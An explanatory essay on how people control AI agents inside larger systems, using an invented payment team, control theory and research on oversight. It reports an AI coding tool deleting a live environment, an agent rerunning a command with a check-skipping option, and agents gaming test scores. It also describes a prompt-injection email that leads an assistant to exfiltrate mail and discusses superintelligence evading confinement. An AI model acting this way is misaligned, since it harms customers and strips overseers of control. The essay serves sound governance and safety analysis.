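# Human control of AI agents inside larger systems of people, software and machines

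## What is a composite system of people and AI, and what does controlling it mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that change things outside it, such as tools for editing files, sending messages or restarting a server. Companies seldom run an agent by itself. People assign it work and check the results, ordinary software passes those results on, company rules determine who must approve what, and other agents may do part of the job. The customer receives the combined result. Human control therefore has to cover both the agent and the larger system around it, and a company can control one well while having little control over the other.

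An imaginary team keeps a payment service running for online shops. Customers who pay in yen, a currency without cents, have complained that their receipts show a hundred times the price. An engineer describes the fault in a message. A coding agent finds the code responsible and rewrites it. A testing agent writes tests for the new code, runs them and sends every failure back to the coding agent, which tries again. When the tests pass, the engineer reads the change and approves it. An automatic release tool then releases the change to a few servers, measures the share of payments that fail, and restores the old version if that share exceeds a fixed limit. A manager on call receives a message when something breaks at night, and she can freeze all releases.

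Real payment companies already work in roughly this way. Stripe, whose code handles well over $1 trillion of payments a year, describes its in-house coding agents in Stripe's *Minions*. An engineer typically starts one from a chat message, and it works without further contact until it has a proposed change ready for review. Fixed code takes over between the agent's steps, so that required checks always run. Each week Stripe merges more than a thousand such changes, which people have reviewed but in which they have written no line. (The account is the company's own, in a post that also advertises for engineers.)

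A composite system is a set of people, AI components, other software, machines and rules that together produce an outcome. The invented team, its agents, its release tool and its approval rule make up one such system. A component is one part of the system, such as an agent, a tool or a person in a role. If the engineer is also the manager on call at night, she counts as two components. Researchers mostly use the older term "socio-technical system", which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines as a combination of humans and technology structured in a particular way to produce specific results. *The Missing Variable* (2025) adds organisational elements to the human and technical ones. These matter because a rule, such as the one requiring an engineer to approve every change, affects what reaches customers just as software does.

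There is less agreement about which components count as agents, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions that include goal-directed behaviour and the capacity to operate without outside guidance. Under the definition given at the start, the invented team has two agents. The release tool is not an agent because it follows a fixed rule, although it is the component that changes what customers pay.

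### Where the system ends

An analyst has to decide what belongs to the system and what is outside it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) shows the difficulty with a factory line where machines make a product and human inspectors reject the bad pieces. The analyst can describe the machines as the system and the inspectors as people who oversee it from outside, or describe the same factory line as one system that includes both the machines and the inspectors.

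Manheim and Homewood hold that where to draw the system's boundary is a management choice with practical effects. In the invented team, if the boundary includes only the two agents, the engineer is their overseer, and a bad change that gets past her is the agents' error, which she failed to catch. If the boundary also includes her, her review is a component with its own failure rate, and someone should ask how many changes she reads in a day and how often she finds a problem. The second description is more useful to a team that wants fewer bad charges, because it treats the reviewer's workload as something the team can adjust.

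The same question arises inside a single AI product. Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this step can filter out unacceptable material. To someone who looks only at the underlying model, the filtering looks like a later, external check. Manheim and Homewood count the whole reasoning model as the system, so they treat a harmful answer as a failure of an existing control rather than evidence that there was none.

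Safety analysts sometimes state where they draw the system boundary. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which models a generic AI company that uses its own models internally, draws it around the organisation. Public arguments about accidents tend to leave the boundary unstated, as in the case of a service interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the 13-hour interruption came after engineers let an AI coding tool named Kiro make changes and it began deleting and recreating the environment, according to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon answered that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same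 result.

The two sides disagree over some facts, including whether a second incident affected AWS at all, but much of their dispute is about where to draw the boundary of the system. Amazon's position is defensible if the system is Kiro alone, because the tool acted within the access it had and the mistake lay with whoever granted that access. In a wider system that includes the engineer, the tool, the access role and the approval rules, the tool's choice of action and the loose access both contributed. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a remedy that fits the wider boundary.

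### Control, influence and oversight

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and then reliably achieve them, where the goals are plausibly achievable and not certain to happen anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control winning, because playing the lottery is not a reliable way to win. The paper calls whoever sets the goal the "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach it the "system". The two may overlap, as when a teacher sets goals for a class and is also part of the system for reaching them. A delivery company has goals for its fleet, and each driver has goals for one truck.

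The question "Is it under control?" is therefore incomplete until someone says who is supposed to be in control and at what level. In the invented team, the engineer may get exactly the code change she asked for while the manager has no control over how the night's releases affect the service as a whole.

Older definitions are narrower. In the military texts that Chin and colleagues review, control is a commander's authority over the activities of subordinates. In management, it is the process managers use to make sure their staff carry out a strategy. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, understood control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate behaviour towards a goal. The control loop comes from that tradition. It is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening that keeps a system on target. For example, a thermostat reads the temperature,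 compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off.

Some social theorists deny that anyone can control an organisation in this way. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can perturb a social system but not command it, and they recommend watching how it works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who does this and reliably gets the desired outcome is in control, if imperfectly. The reply is fair, but it depends heavily on the word "reliably", which they leave to each context to define. Two managers could therefore disagree about whether anyone controls the same payment service. To settle this, the invented team would need a figure, such as the share of wrong charges it will tolerate in a month.

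Influence is weaker than control because it changes what a component or person is likely to do without determining it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a kind of agent whose user acts as a consultant. The user can influence the agent by sending it messages and requesting changes, but may be unable to edit its output or take over the task. The user can still pause the agent, and so has a little control. In the invented team, an engineer influences the coding agent when she writes "leave the currency table alone" in its instructions. If she removes its write access to the table, she controls that part of its behaviour, because the agent can no longer change the table.

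Oversight means observing and reviewing what a system does, with a way to have it corrected. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight, which they distinguish mainly by timing and purpose. Control is applied before or during operation, by technical or operational means, to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to prevent future ones. For example, a bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent transfer, and oversight when it finds the transfer the next morning and reverses it. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to intervene, so engineers set its limits beforehand and rely entirely on control.

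The line between control and oversight is not sharp. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which people watch a system in real time and intervene, and preventative oversight, such as having a team attack a system before launch to find its weak points. They grant that preventative oversight ultimately requires control, because finding a danger prevents nothing unless someone can act on it. The manager on call in the invented team needs the power to freeze releases for the same reason. Without it, she would learn of a problem sooner from the midnight message but could not act on it.

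Others distinguish control from oversight differently. Cullen and Brennan, in a study of company boards that Manheim and Homewood cite, define control as both observation and the capacity for direct action, and oversight as watching others' activities without acting oneself. Ho-Dac and Martinez, writing on the EU's AI Act, treat control as direct human action and oversight as a broader supervisory role. Researchers in the field known as "AI control" count attack exercises as control, while Manheim and Homewood count them as oversight. The confusion matters legally because the AI Act relies on human oversight. Manheim and Homewood complain that no evidence or clear requirements accompany the claim that such oversight makes AI possible to regulate. "Meaningful human control" is a stricter idea, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that an identifiable person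 remain answerable for it.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not its owners allow it. The invented team's coding agent, for example, can write a command that empties a database. Permission is what the agent may do, within limits enforced by something other than the agent. For example, the database accepts only read requests from the agent's account. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The coding agent has little autonomy if it must ask the engineer before every edit, and a lot if it works through the night on a list of faults.

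Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without anyone looking at its results.

Confusing capability, permission and autonomy leads to the wrong repair. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives an example. A company lets an assistant read a user's mailbox to summarise new messages, but the add-on that connects it to the mailbox can also send mail. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could install an add-on that only reads mail, which cuts capability (OWASP's word is "functionality"),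 or log in to the mail service with read-only access, which cuts permission. The developer could also require the user to press "send" on every draft, which cuts autonomy but adds a step for the user each time. The other two repairs leave the assistant as independent as before.

OWASP also advises developers to have the downstream system check whether an action is allowed, rather than rely on the model to judge. An attacker's email that misleads a model about its task may also mislead it about its authority. Practitioners have grown more worried about excessive agency, which has risen from sixth place to third in OWASP's newer ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

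Stripe gives its agents high autonomy but narrow permissions. It lets them work without asking a person at each step because they run on machines with no connection to live systems or the internet. In the AWS case, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that this was "not an AI autonomy issue". But a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. If both accounts are accurate, the agent had too much permission and too much autonomy, and a narrower access role or a second person's approval might have prevented the interruption.

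### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe human control by where a person stands relative to a control loop. With a human in the loop, the process stops until the person acts. A human on the loop watches while the process runs and can step in. When the human is out of the loop, the process runs and nobody can intervene in time, though someone may study the records later.

The phrases suit a process that has one loop. Manheim and Homewood trace the assumption of a single loop in the usual scales of autonomy levels to a cycle that the American military strategist John Boyd described: observe, orient, decide, act. The scales are based on whether a person is inside or outside that cycle, and they mostly cover deciding and acting. Boyd put nearly all the complexity into "orient", the work of making sense of a situation. Critics of the scales also find problems at this stage, for instance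 when a person loses track of what the system is doing or when circumstances change around it.

The invented team has at least four loops. In the first, the coding agent and the testing agent pass code back and forth dozens of times before the engineer sees any of it, so she is out of that loop. She is in the second, because no change goes live without her approval, and this is the only one of the four that a company describes when it says "we keep a human in the loop". In the third, the release tool measures failed payments and restores old versions within seconds, faster than a person could. The manager is on the fourth, a slower loop that covers the whole night.

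A person can leave a loop without losing control. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI Infused Systems* (2022) criticises the idea of automation levels for assuming that more automation means less control for the user. A programmable thermostat gives a householder better control of the temperature, and cruise control gives a driver better control of speed. The automatic release tool probably gives the invented team's manager more control over failed payments than she would have if she had to wake up and restore each old version by hand.

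### When every part works and the result is wrong

Suppose the yen repair goes live in the invented team. The coding agent has corrected a shared function that returned a figure a hundred times too large, and the receipts are now right. But the charging code has divided that figure by a hundred for years to compensate for the error, and it still does, so customers in Japan now pay one hundredth of the price. The testing agent wrote its tests from the engineer's message, which mentioned only receipts, and the engineer saw that every test had passed. The release tool counts failed payments, so it doesn't detect the error, because these payments succeed.

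The manager can freeze releases but has no reason to, since nothing she can see has gone wrong. Control requires a loop in which someone can sense the right thing, reach a decision and intervene before the losses mount, and nobody on this team has one for the amounts charged. More attentive reading by the engineer might have helped, but Manheim and Homewood doubt that it generally would. They argue that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful, because very often even the developers do not understand what a change will affect. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) treats human control as a requirement that the whole socio-technical system has to address.

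Understanding the whole system is a separate difficulty. No single component caused the undercharging, which came from the interaction between a correct repair and an old workaround. Behaviour that arises from interactions between parts is called emergent. *The Missing Variable* argues that safety analysts therefore cannot predict certain accidents by studying each component in isolation. Here, a reviewer could have approved both agents, the release tool and the engineer separately and still missed the fault.

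The team had also never specified how far the coding agent could go alone. Such a specification would start with an operating domain, the stated conditions under which a system may act with a given autonomy. Here, the domain might cover receipts and exclude any function that the charging code uses. If a repair led outside that domain, the specification would require a handover, the transfer of a task between an AI component and a person in either direction. It would also name a fallback state, the condition the system enters when it may not or cannot continue. For example, a finished change could stay off the live servers until the engineer is back at her desk. The invented team had only the rule that an engineer approves every change, and the engineer had approved this one.

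## What must hold for a person to be in control of the whole?

The yen error got through in the invented team even though people had the power to stop it. Chin and colleagues list four conditions for control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. The system that pursues those goals needs a working control loop. It also needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. If the system contains smaller systems with their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal and with each other. Chin and colleagues consider some control lost, though not necessarily all, when any of these conditions fails.

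### How the conditions fail

People who cannot change a small goal may fail to reach the larger goal it serves. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can take another road, book a later flight or, if there is a storm at his destination, go home. If he refuses to leave his planned route, he misses the flight and loses the holiday. A group can also lose the ability to set any goal, as when a parliament cannot convene. Suppose the invented team's coding agent works to a target of 200 closed fault reports a month, and the only person who had authority to change it has left the company. The manager on call can stop the agent for a night, but she cannot change its target.

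A control loop can break at sensing, deciding or intervening. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew lost control of the aircraft. In 1986, engineers had identified the danger that the space shuttle Challenger's rubber seals would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers launched anyway and the shuttle exploded. An intervention can also come too late, as when a doctor chooses the right antibiotic but the hospital takes too long to obtain it. Some sensing failures are harder to spot because the data are accurate but come from the wrong source. For example, a bus company that counts only the users of its timetable app may cut routes that older passengers without the app depend on.

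Aligned goals need not be identical. A delivery company has no reason to care whether a driver wants to learn the guitar, so long as he practises outside working hours. Problems arise where goals interact, as in Chin and colleagues' example of one manager who dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output. Each serves the company, but their combined effect is only staff turnover. A poor measure can also make goals diverge. The bank Wells Fargo faced accusations that it rewarded staff too heavily for the number of accounts each customer held, which led them to open fake ones. In the invented team, a coding agent that scores points for passing tests and a testing agent that scores points for finishing quickly could both score well with very few tests.

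Stricter alignment often leaves a system with fewer ways to respond. If the invented team bars its coding agent from every function that the charging code uses, the team prevents the yen error but also stops the agent from repairing those functions at three in the morning. Giving up some control over a component may therefore improve control over the result. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls this a "control paradox". Chin and colleagues apply it to knowledge workers, who may need freedom in how they work to find the best solution to a complex problem.

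The conditions also overlap. In the Challenger accident, the failure of the seals looks like a lack of variety, since they could not cope with the cold. NASA's decision to launch that morning looks like misalignment, since the goal of launching often conflicted with the goal of launching safely. The list is more useful for finding questions to ask than for sorting accidents into types. A team cannot use it to work out how much of each property is enough, because Chin and colleagues support it with examples rather than measurements, although there is a theorem for requisite variety.

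### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby derived the law from a simple game. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), two players look at a table of outcomes. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row. Player R, for regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is acceptable.

The basic form of the law assumes that no column of the table contains the same outcome twice, so any single response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. Suppose 12 faults can strike the invented payment service, and the manager has three responses: freeze releases, restore the previous version, or send payments through a backup processor. Each response can produce a given outcome, such as "all payments correct", for at most one fault, so at most three of the 12 faults can end that way.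 However well she chooses, the 12 faults lead to at least 12 / 3 = 4 different outcomes, and some payments will go wrong for at least nine of the faults.

In general, *r* disturbances met by *c* responses leave at least *r/c* outcomes. Ashby usually measures variety by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

With logarithms to base 2, the manager's case gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, which again means at least four outcomes. Even 12 responses would not guarantee success, because there might be a fault for which none of them produces correct payments.

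Ashby points out that his law does not depend on experiment. It describes which arrangements of a table are possible, so a new machine can change the table but cannot refute the law. In practice, the assumption that no outcome repeats within a column is often false. For instance, restoring the previous version gives the same result for nearly any fault that arrived with the latest release. Ashby notes that if each response gives the same outcome for *k* disturbances, the minimum number of distinct outcomes falls to *r/(ck)*. With *k* = 4, the manager's 12 faults and three responses give 12 / (3 × 4) = 1, and the law no longer rules out complete success.

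The popular version of the law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn reject that version as a general rule because it ignores buffering, the absorption of disturbances without any specific response. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment.

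*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, relies on the stronger reading. It argues that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy while human variety stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". This conclusion does not follow from Ashby's theorem, because much of the agents' variety may never affect the outcome. A coding agent can try a thousand ways to alter the currency table, but none will change it if the agent has no write access.

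The inequality in *The CASE Framework* does not establish the claim either. It requires H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight. In standard information theory notation, the right-hand side is the information the two share, which can never exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore meets the requirement, including one who approves everything without looking, for whom both sides are zero. The paper's practical advice is sounder than its mathematics. It recommends giving people tools that extend what they can handle, narrowing what agents can do, and letting each team supervise its own agents within limits the company sets.

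*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law more cautiously, describing its argument as an application of the law and not a proof. It argues that a single audit cannot be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because the audit happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The argument requires no counting, since an inspector who visits in March cannot respond to what an agent first does in April.

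Responses also help only if a person has the information to choose between them. Ashby shows that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, likewise treats the information channel as a possible bottleneck even when the controller is otherwise powerful enough. Suppose the invented team's manager has 12 buttons, but her alarm can send only two different messages. Until she investigates further, she can match at most two responses to the 12 faults. Under the original assumption about columns, at least six outcomes remain, so better alarms would help her more than another button would.

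Rules and habits can also make responses unavailable. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours. If using the invented team's backup processor requires a signature from a finance director who is asleep, the manager has two responses at night instead of three.

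### Controllability and observability

A related question in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, is whether commands can move every part of a system to where someone wants it. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out exactly when they can for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes.

Consider a system with two parts, of which only the first receives commands:

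x₁′ = u

x₂′ = a · x₁

Here *u* is the command, x₁ and x₂ are the states of the two parts, and the prime marks mean "rate of change". A truck on a straight road is roughly such a system. The driver uses the accelerator and brake (*u*) to change how fast the wheels turn (x₁), and the turning wheels change how far the truck has travelled (x₂). The driver can affect the distance only through the wheels. The number *a* is the coupling between the two parts, which is positive when the tyres grip and zero when the wheels spin on ice.

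Kalman's test lists the directions in which commands can push the system. The command acts directly on the first part, which gives the column (1, 0), and acts on the second part through the first, which gives the column (0, *a*). Engineers call the system controllable if these columns are independent, because combinations of them can then reach every state. For a general system x′ = Ax + Bu with *n* state variables, the columns are those of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and together they must have rank *n*. For the truck, the two columns form a matrix with determinant *a*, so the driver can steer both parts unless *a* is zero. If *a* is zero, accelerating does not change the truck's position.

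The invented team has a similar gap. The engineer can instruct the coding agent, which hands its work to the testing agent. But the testing agent writes its tests from the original fault report. If nothing the coding agent passes on affects which tests it writes, the coupling is zero, and no instruction to the coding agent will get the amounts charged tested. The engineer needs either a connection between the two agents or a way to instruct the testing agent directly. (This is an analogy, since AI agents do not obey linear equations.)

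A system can pass Kalman's test and still be hard to control. If *a* is 0.001, the system still passes, but the driver must hold the first part at 1,000 for one unit of time, or at 1 for 1,000 units of time, to move the second part by one unit. A system may also be able to reach a state but not stay in it. A truck can pass the ten-kilometre post at 60 km/h, but it cannot stay there at that speed.

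Observability is the matching property for sensing. A system is observable if someone can work out the state of all its parts from what they measure. A driver who records only the distance travelled can calculate the speed of the wheels from how the distance changes, provided *a* is not zero. But if the driver sees only the speedometer, they cannot work out where the truck is without knowing where it started. The truck is then controllable but not observable. The amounts that the invented team charged were, in effect, also controllable but not observable.

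Both tests assume that someone knows the equations. If the driver doesn't realise that the truck is in reverse, *a* has the opposite sign from the one he expects, and pressing the accelerator to move forward takes him further back. Drawing on Kalman and later control theorists, Manheim and Homewood argue that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They conclude that if the context changes or nobody constrains what an AI system may do, it will be impossible to design controls that limit its failures, at least until researchers can build reliable models of the world with provable claims.

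"Impossible" seems too strong, because feedback can make up for some ignorance. Cruise control can hold a car's speed on a hill that isn't in its design, because the hill changes the car's speed, which the controller measures and can correct. But an agent that finds a new route to the customer database may change nothing that anyone measures.

### When a fault spreads faster than people can respond

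Kalman's test determines whether commands can bring a system to a state in some finite time, but a company usually has a deadline. Suppose a faulty release in the invented team spreads evenly and reaches every customer in 4 minutes. The manager needs 3 minutes to notice the fault, 5 to understand it and 2 to reverse the release, 10 in all. By then every customer has had the faulty version for 6 to 10 minutes. She has the right information, the right response and the authority to use it, but not enough time to stop the release before it reaches everyone.

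*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with the example of a prehistoric throwing spear. A tool gets out of control when people can no longer influence it strongly enough before it takes effect. For the payment service, this means that sensing a fault, deciding what to do and intervening must together take less time than the fault takes to do unacceptable damage.

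The team can meet that condition by slowing the release. If the new version takes 40 minutes to reach everyone, the same ten-minute response limits the fault to 25 per cent of customers. To limit it to 5 per cent, the team would have to spread the release over 200 minutes. The team could also automate the stop with a tool that detects the fault and halts the release within 30 seconds. This would limit the fault to 12.5 per cent of customers in the original four-minute release and 1.25 per cent in the 40-minute one.

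Ashby separates the regulator, which counteracts disturbances, from the controller, who chooses the target. If the regulator works perfectly, the controller has complete control over the outcome without dealing with any disturbances. An automatic stop puts the manager in the controller's position, because she sets the tolerable share of failed payments and the release tool enforces that limit.

Both repairs have drawbacks. A slow release delays good changes as much as bad ones. It also exposes fewer customers at first, so an alarm set to trigger after a fixed number of failures will go off later, and the ten minutes may become fifteen. The automatic stop works only for faults that the tool measures. The original ten-minute figure also depends on the manager being awake and attentive, and people who supervise machines for long periods often are not.

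Flemisch and colleagues report that programs made about three-quarters of trades on US stock markets in 2018, at a speed and scale that people can no longer manage. On 6 May 2010, trading programs, together with other factors, caused a sudden crash, and the markets then came under additional rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) predicts similar trouble with AI agents and warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not work, particularly when agents take irreversible actions. In the invented team, for example, restoring the old code does not refund anyone.

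### Is advanced AI uncontrollable in principle?

A team can slow its releases because it can hold its software back, but Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that no method can fully control advanced AI. He observes that AI safety research assumes the control problem can be solved, although nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it can. He aims to show that full control is impossible in the sense of a mathematical proof from stated axioms, rather than in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that", a distinction he takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

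Yampolskiy's argument is narrower than the general claim suggests. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a method good enough for the hardest case would also handle the easier ones. He is right about that, but the easier cases may have solutions even if the hardest has none. He accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He leaves the cases in between for future work, and an agent that repairs receipts is one of them.

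Yampolskiy also sets a stricter standard than Chin and colleagues. He accepts that people might build safer AI, but he rejects anything less than complete safety where human extinction is at stake. Chin and colleagues ask only for reliable control. They hold that nobody has absolute control over anything, since no control loop is perfect and no system can counteract every possible disturbance. One can therefore consistently believe that people can control an AI system reliably but cannot guarantee that control.

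Chin and colleagues also argue that a person can control an outcome without controlling every component. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. A delivery company that loses a truck can send another, but it couldn't make its deliveries if an earthquake stopped most of its drivers. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. A system can therefore absorb failures in its parts, up to a limit that depends on how it is built.

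This reply works against the claim that people have lost control of everything because they don't control one agent. It is weaker against Yampolskiy's worst case. Sheep don't plan how to get past the fence or the dog. In Ashby's game, the regulator sees the disturbance before it responds, and nobody can rewrite the table. But a superintelligence might hide its moves and change the rules. The reply also assumes that the subsystems' goals are sufficiently aligned, and Yampolskiy doubts anyone can ensure that.

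Yampolskiy defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He considers literal obedience undesirable because orders can be ambiguous or contradictory. The disagreement is over whether the rest of a system could contain such an intelligence. He regards confinement, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires as temporary measures at best. Manheim and Homewood are less categorical, but they also find it far from clear that anyone can ever control frontier AI robustly.

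Concentrating on superintelligence can also hide losses of control that much simpler systems cause. Chin and colleagues point to courts flooded with fake evidence made with AI, and to research journals flooded with fake submissions. The people who run these institutions can lose control because there is too much to check, even though no AI system has gained control of anything.

For the invented team, the practical version of the dispute is about who can change the release tool. If the coding agent has no access to the tool, the tool will still restore the old version when too many payments fail, even if the agent writes bad code. If the agent can edit the tool's limit, it can disable the check on its own releases. The manager would then have to control the agent itself to control the share of payments that fail.

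## By what means can people steer one AI component?

If the manager in the invented team keeps the coding agent away from the release tool, she steers it before it starts work. She can also interrupt the agent halfway through a job or undo its changes the next morning. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sorts such means by time and by layer, using a framework she developed with Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum. The technical layer is the system itself, with its inputs and outputs. The socio-technical layer covers the people who operate the system and how they interact with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise them. Each layer has a before, a during and an after, which makes nine cells. The invented team might fill them like this:

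| Layer | Before operation | During operation | After operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Choose the agent's tools and limit its access | Halt the agent after a set number of failed attempts | Restore the previous version of the code |
| Socio-technical | Edit the agent's plan | Interrupt the agent, redirect it or take over | Read the change and improve the instructions |
| Governance | Decide which faults agents may repair | Let someone outside the team monitor the agents and suspend them | Review incidents and change the rules |

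Stepping in early usually takes less work. Suppose the coding agent submits a plan for the yen repair, and the third step is to rewrite a function that the charging code also uses. The engineer can strike out that step in seconds. If she interrupts the agent an hour later, she has to find out which files it has already changed, and if she takes over, she also has to work out why it changed them. If she rolls back the changes, she can restore only what the team kept a copy of.

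These acts are of little use unless they take effect. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) give the example of a doctor who disputes an AI system's diagnosis. The system must let the doctor change the result, and the doctor's result must replace the original. In the invented team, the engineer's edit to the plan would achieve nothing if the agent kept working from an earlier copy.

Liu and Xu also want to grade an AI system's authority by risk, which is a decision for the governance layer before operation. They would let AI do data entry on its own and propose content moderation decisions under human supervision. In surgical robots, AI would have only a supporting role, and a person would make the final decision. This is sensible, but someone has to recognise the risk in advance, which can be difficult. The yen repair, for example, looked like a small change to receipts.

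The nine cells depend on each other, as Dutch military practice shows. The UN or NATO issues a mandate for a mission. The rules of engagement follow from the mandate and determine which control settings a weapon may have. After each use of a weapon, the military files a report that goes to the public prosecutor. But lessons from the final review often fail to reach the next mandate, probably because the review is national and the mandate is international. The same could happen to the invented team if its own members reviewed incidents but a separate security department set the agents' permissions.

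Verdiesen applies the framework to autonomous weapons and finds two gaps, both during operation. Once someone has launched a fully autonomous weapon, nobody directs the particular actions it takes to pursue its goal, and no independent institution monitors it. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) suggest in *Human control of AI systems* that continuous auditing could now fill the monitoring gap.

### Supervisor or teammate?

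Engineers call the traditional way of steering a machine that works by itself "supervisory control". The person gives occasional commands and receives occasional feedback, while the machine runs its own continuous control loop. Thomas Sheridan, who studied the remote control of mechanical arms in the 1960s, divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which the engineer in the invented team would carry out roughly as follows:

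1. **Plan.** She decides what the yen repair should achieve and how.
2. **Teach.** She puts the plan into instructions for the coding agent.
3. **Monitor.** She follows the agent's progress and looks for failures.
4. **Intervene.** She takes over when the agent has finished, or interrupts it in an emergency and gives it a new goal.
5. **Learn.** She uses what happened to do better next time, for instance by adding a rule about the charging code.

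The functions help people locate a fault. The engineer could have monitored the yen repair perfectly and still missed the undercharging, because her plan mentioned only receipts.

Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervisory control is poorly suited to systems based on foundation models (large, broadly trained models, including the language models behind most AI agents). These systems process data faster than a person can follow, and they cannot reliably indicate to an operator which tasks they can't do. Their behaviour varies, so the operator doesn't know what would count as abnormal. A display with enough information to judge the system may overwhelm the operator. Operators may also lose their sense of control, and with it their sense of responsibility.

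They favour human-machine teaming instead, in which people and AI systems reallocate tasks as the work develops. Under supervisory control, the engineer might assign the work on receipts to the coding agent and keep the charging code for herself. In a team, the agent might find that the two are connected and hand the connected part to her, while she asks it to search old charges.

Teaming has four requirements. Team members need a shared understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, and ways to report malfunctions and changes of plan. They must sometimes commit to an action, so that any departure from it stands out. They also need conventions, which can develop as they work together repeatedly.

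Tsamados and colleagues conclude that teaming is a better framework than supervisory control for systems based on foundation models, but they present this as a hypothesis that assumes AI research will stay centred on such models. If more predictable designs replaced them, supervisory control might become the main approach again. They also accept that some tasks may be too risky for AI under either approach.

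Their case against supervision is stronger than their case for teaming. They cite a review of 76 empirical studies, most of them done in laboratories with simulated tasks, and note that research on teaming has focused on performance rather than control. They also consider shared understanding the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, partly because the models are hard to interpret and predict, which is also part of what makes supervision difficult.

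Supervisory control includes planning and teaching, which come before anything has gone wrong, contrary to their claim that it only corrects a system when something goes wrong. Some agents, such as Stripe's coding agents, also no longer fit their description of systems that need regular prompting. Such an agent would probably benefit from the habits of a good teammate, such as reporting an unexpected connection, but its supervisor still needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

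### Steering an agent through the components around it

People can also change what an agent does by adjusting the components around it. For example, they can add a test gate, which is a check that a change must pass before it can proceed. If the invented team added a gate that compares the amounts charged before and after each change, the yen repair would fail and the coding agent would have to try again, even though nobody had foreseen this fault.

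A gate controls an agent only if the agent cannot get around it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a permission system for the company's coding agent, describes an agent whose release command failed a preliminary check and which then ran the command again with an option that skips the check. If the invented team's coding agent can use such an option, the gate influences the agent but does not control it.

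Rate limits restrict how often a component accepts requests. Suppose an agent in the invented team starts issuing 30 wrong refunds a minute, and the manager needs ten minutes to stop it. Without a limit, the payment system pays 300 wrong refunds in that time. If it accepts only two refunds a minute, it pays only 20. Like a slow release, the limit also delays correct refunds.

A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses another, so a cautious default covers jobs for which nobody thought about the setting. For example, Anthropic's permission system initially trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and treats other company services as external until the user lists them.

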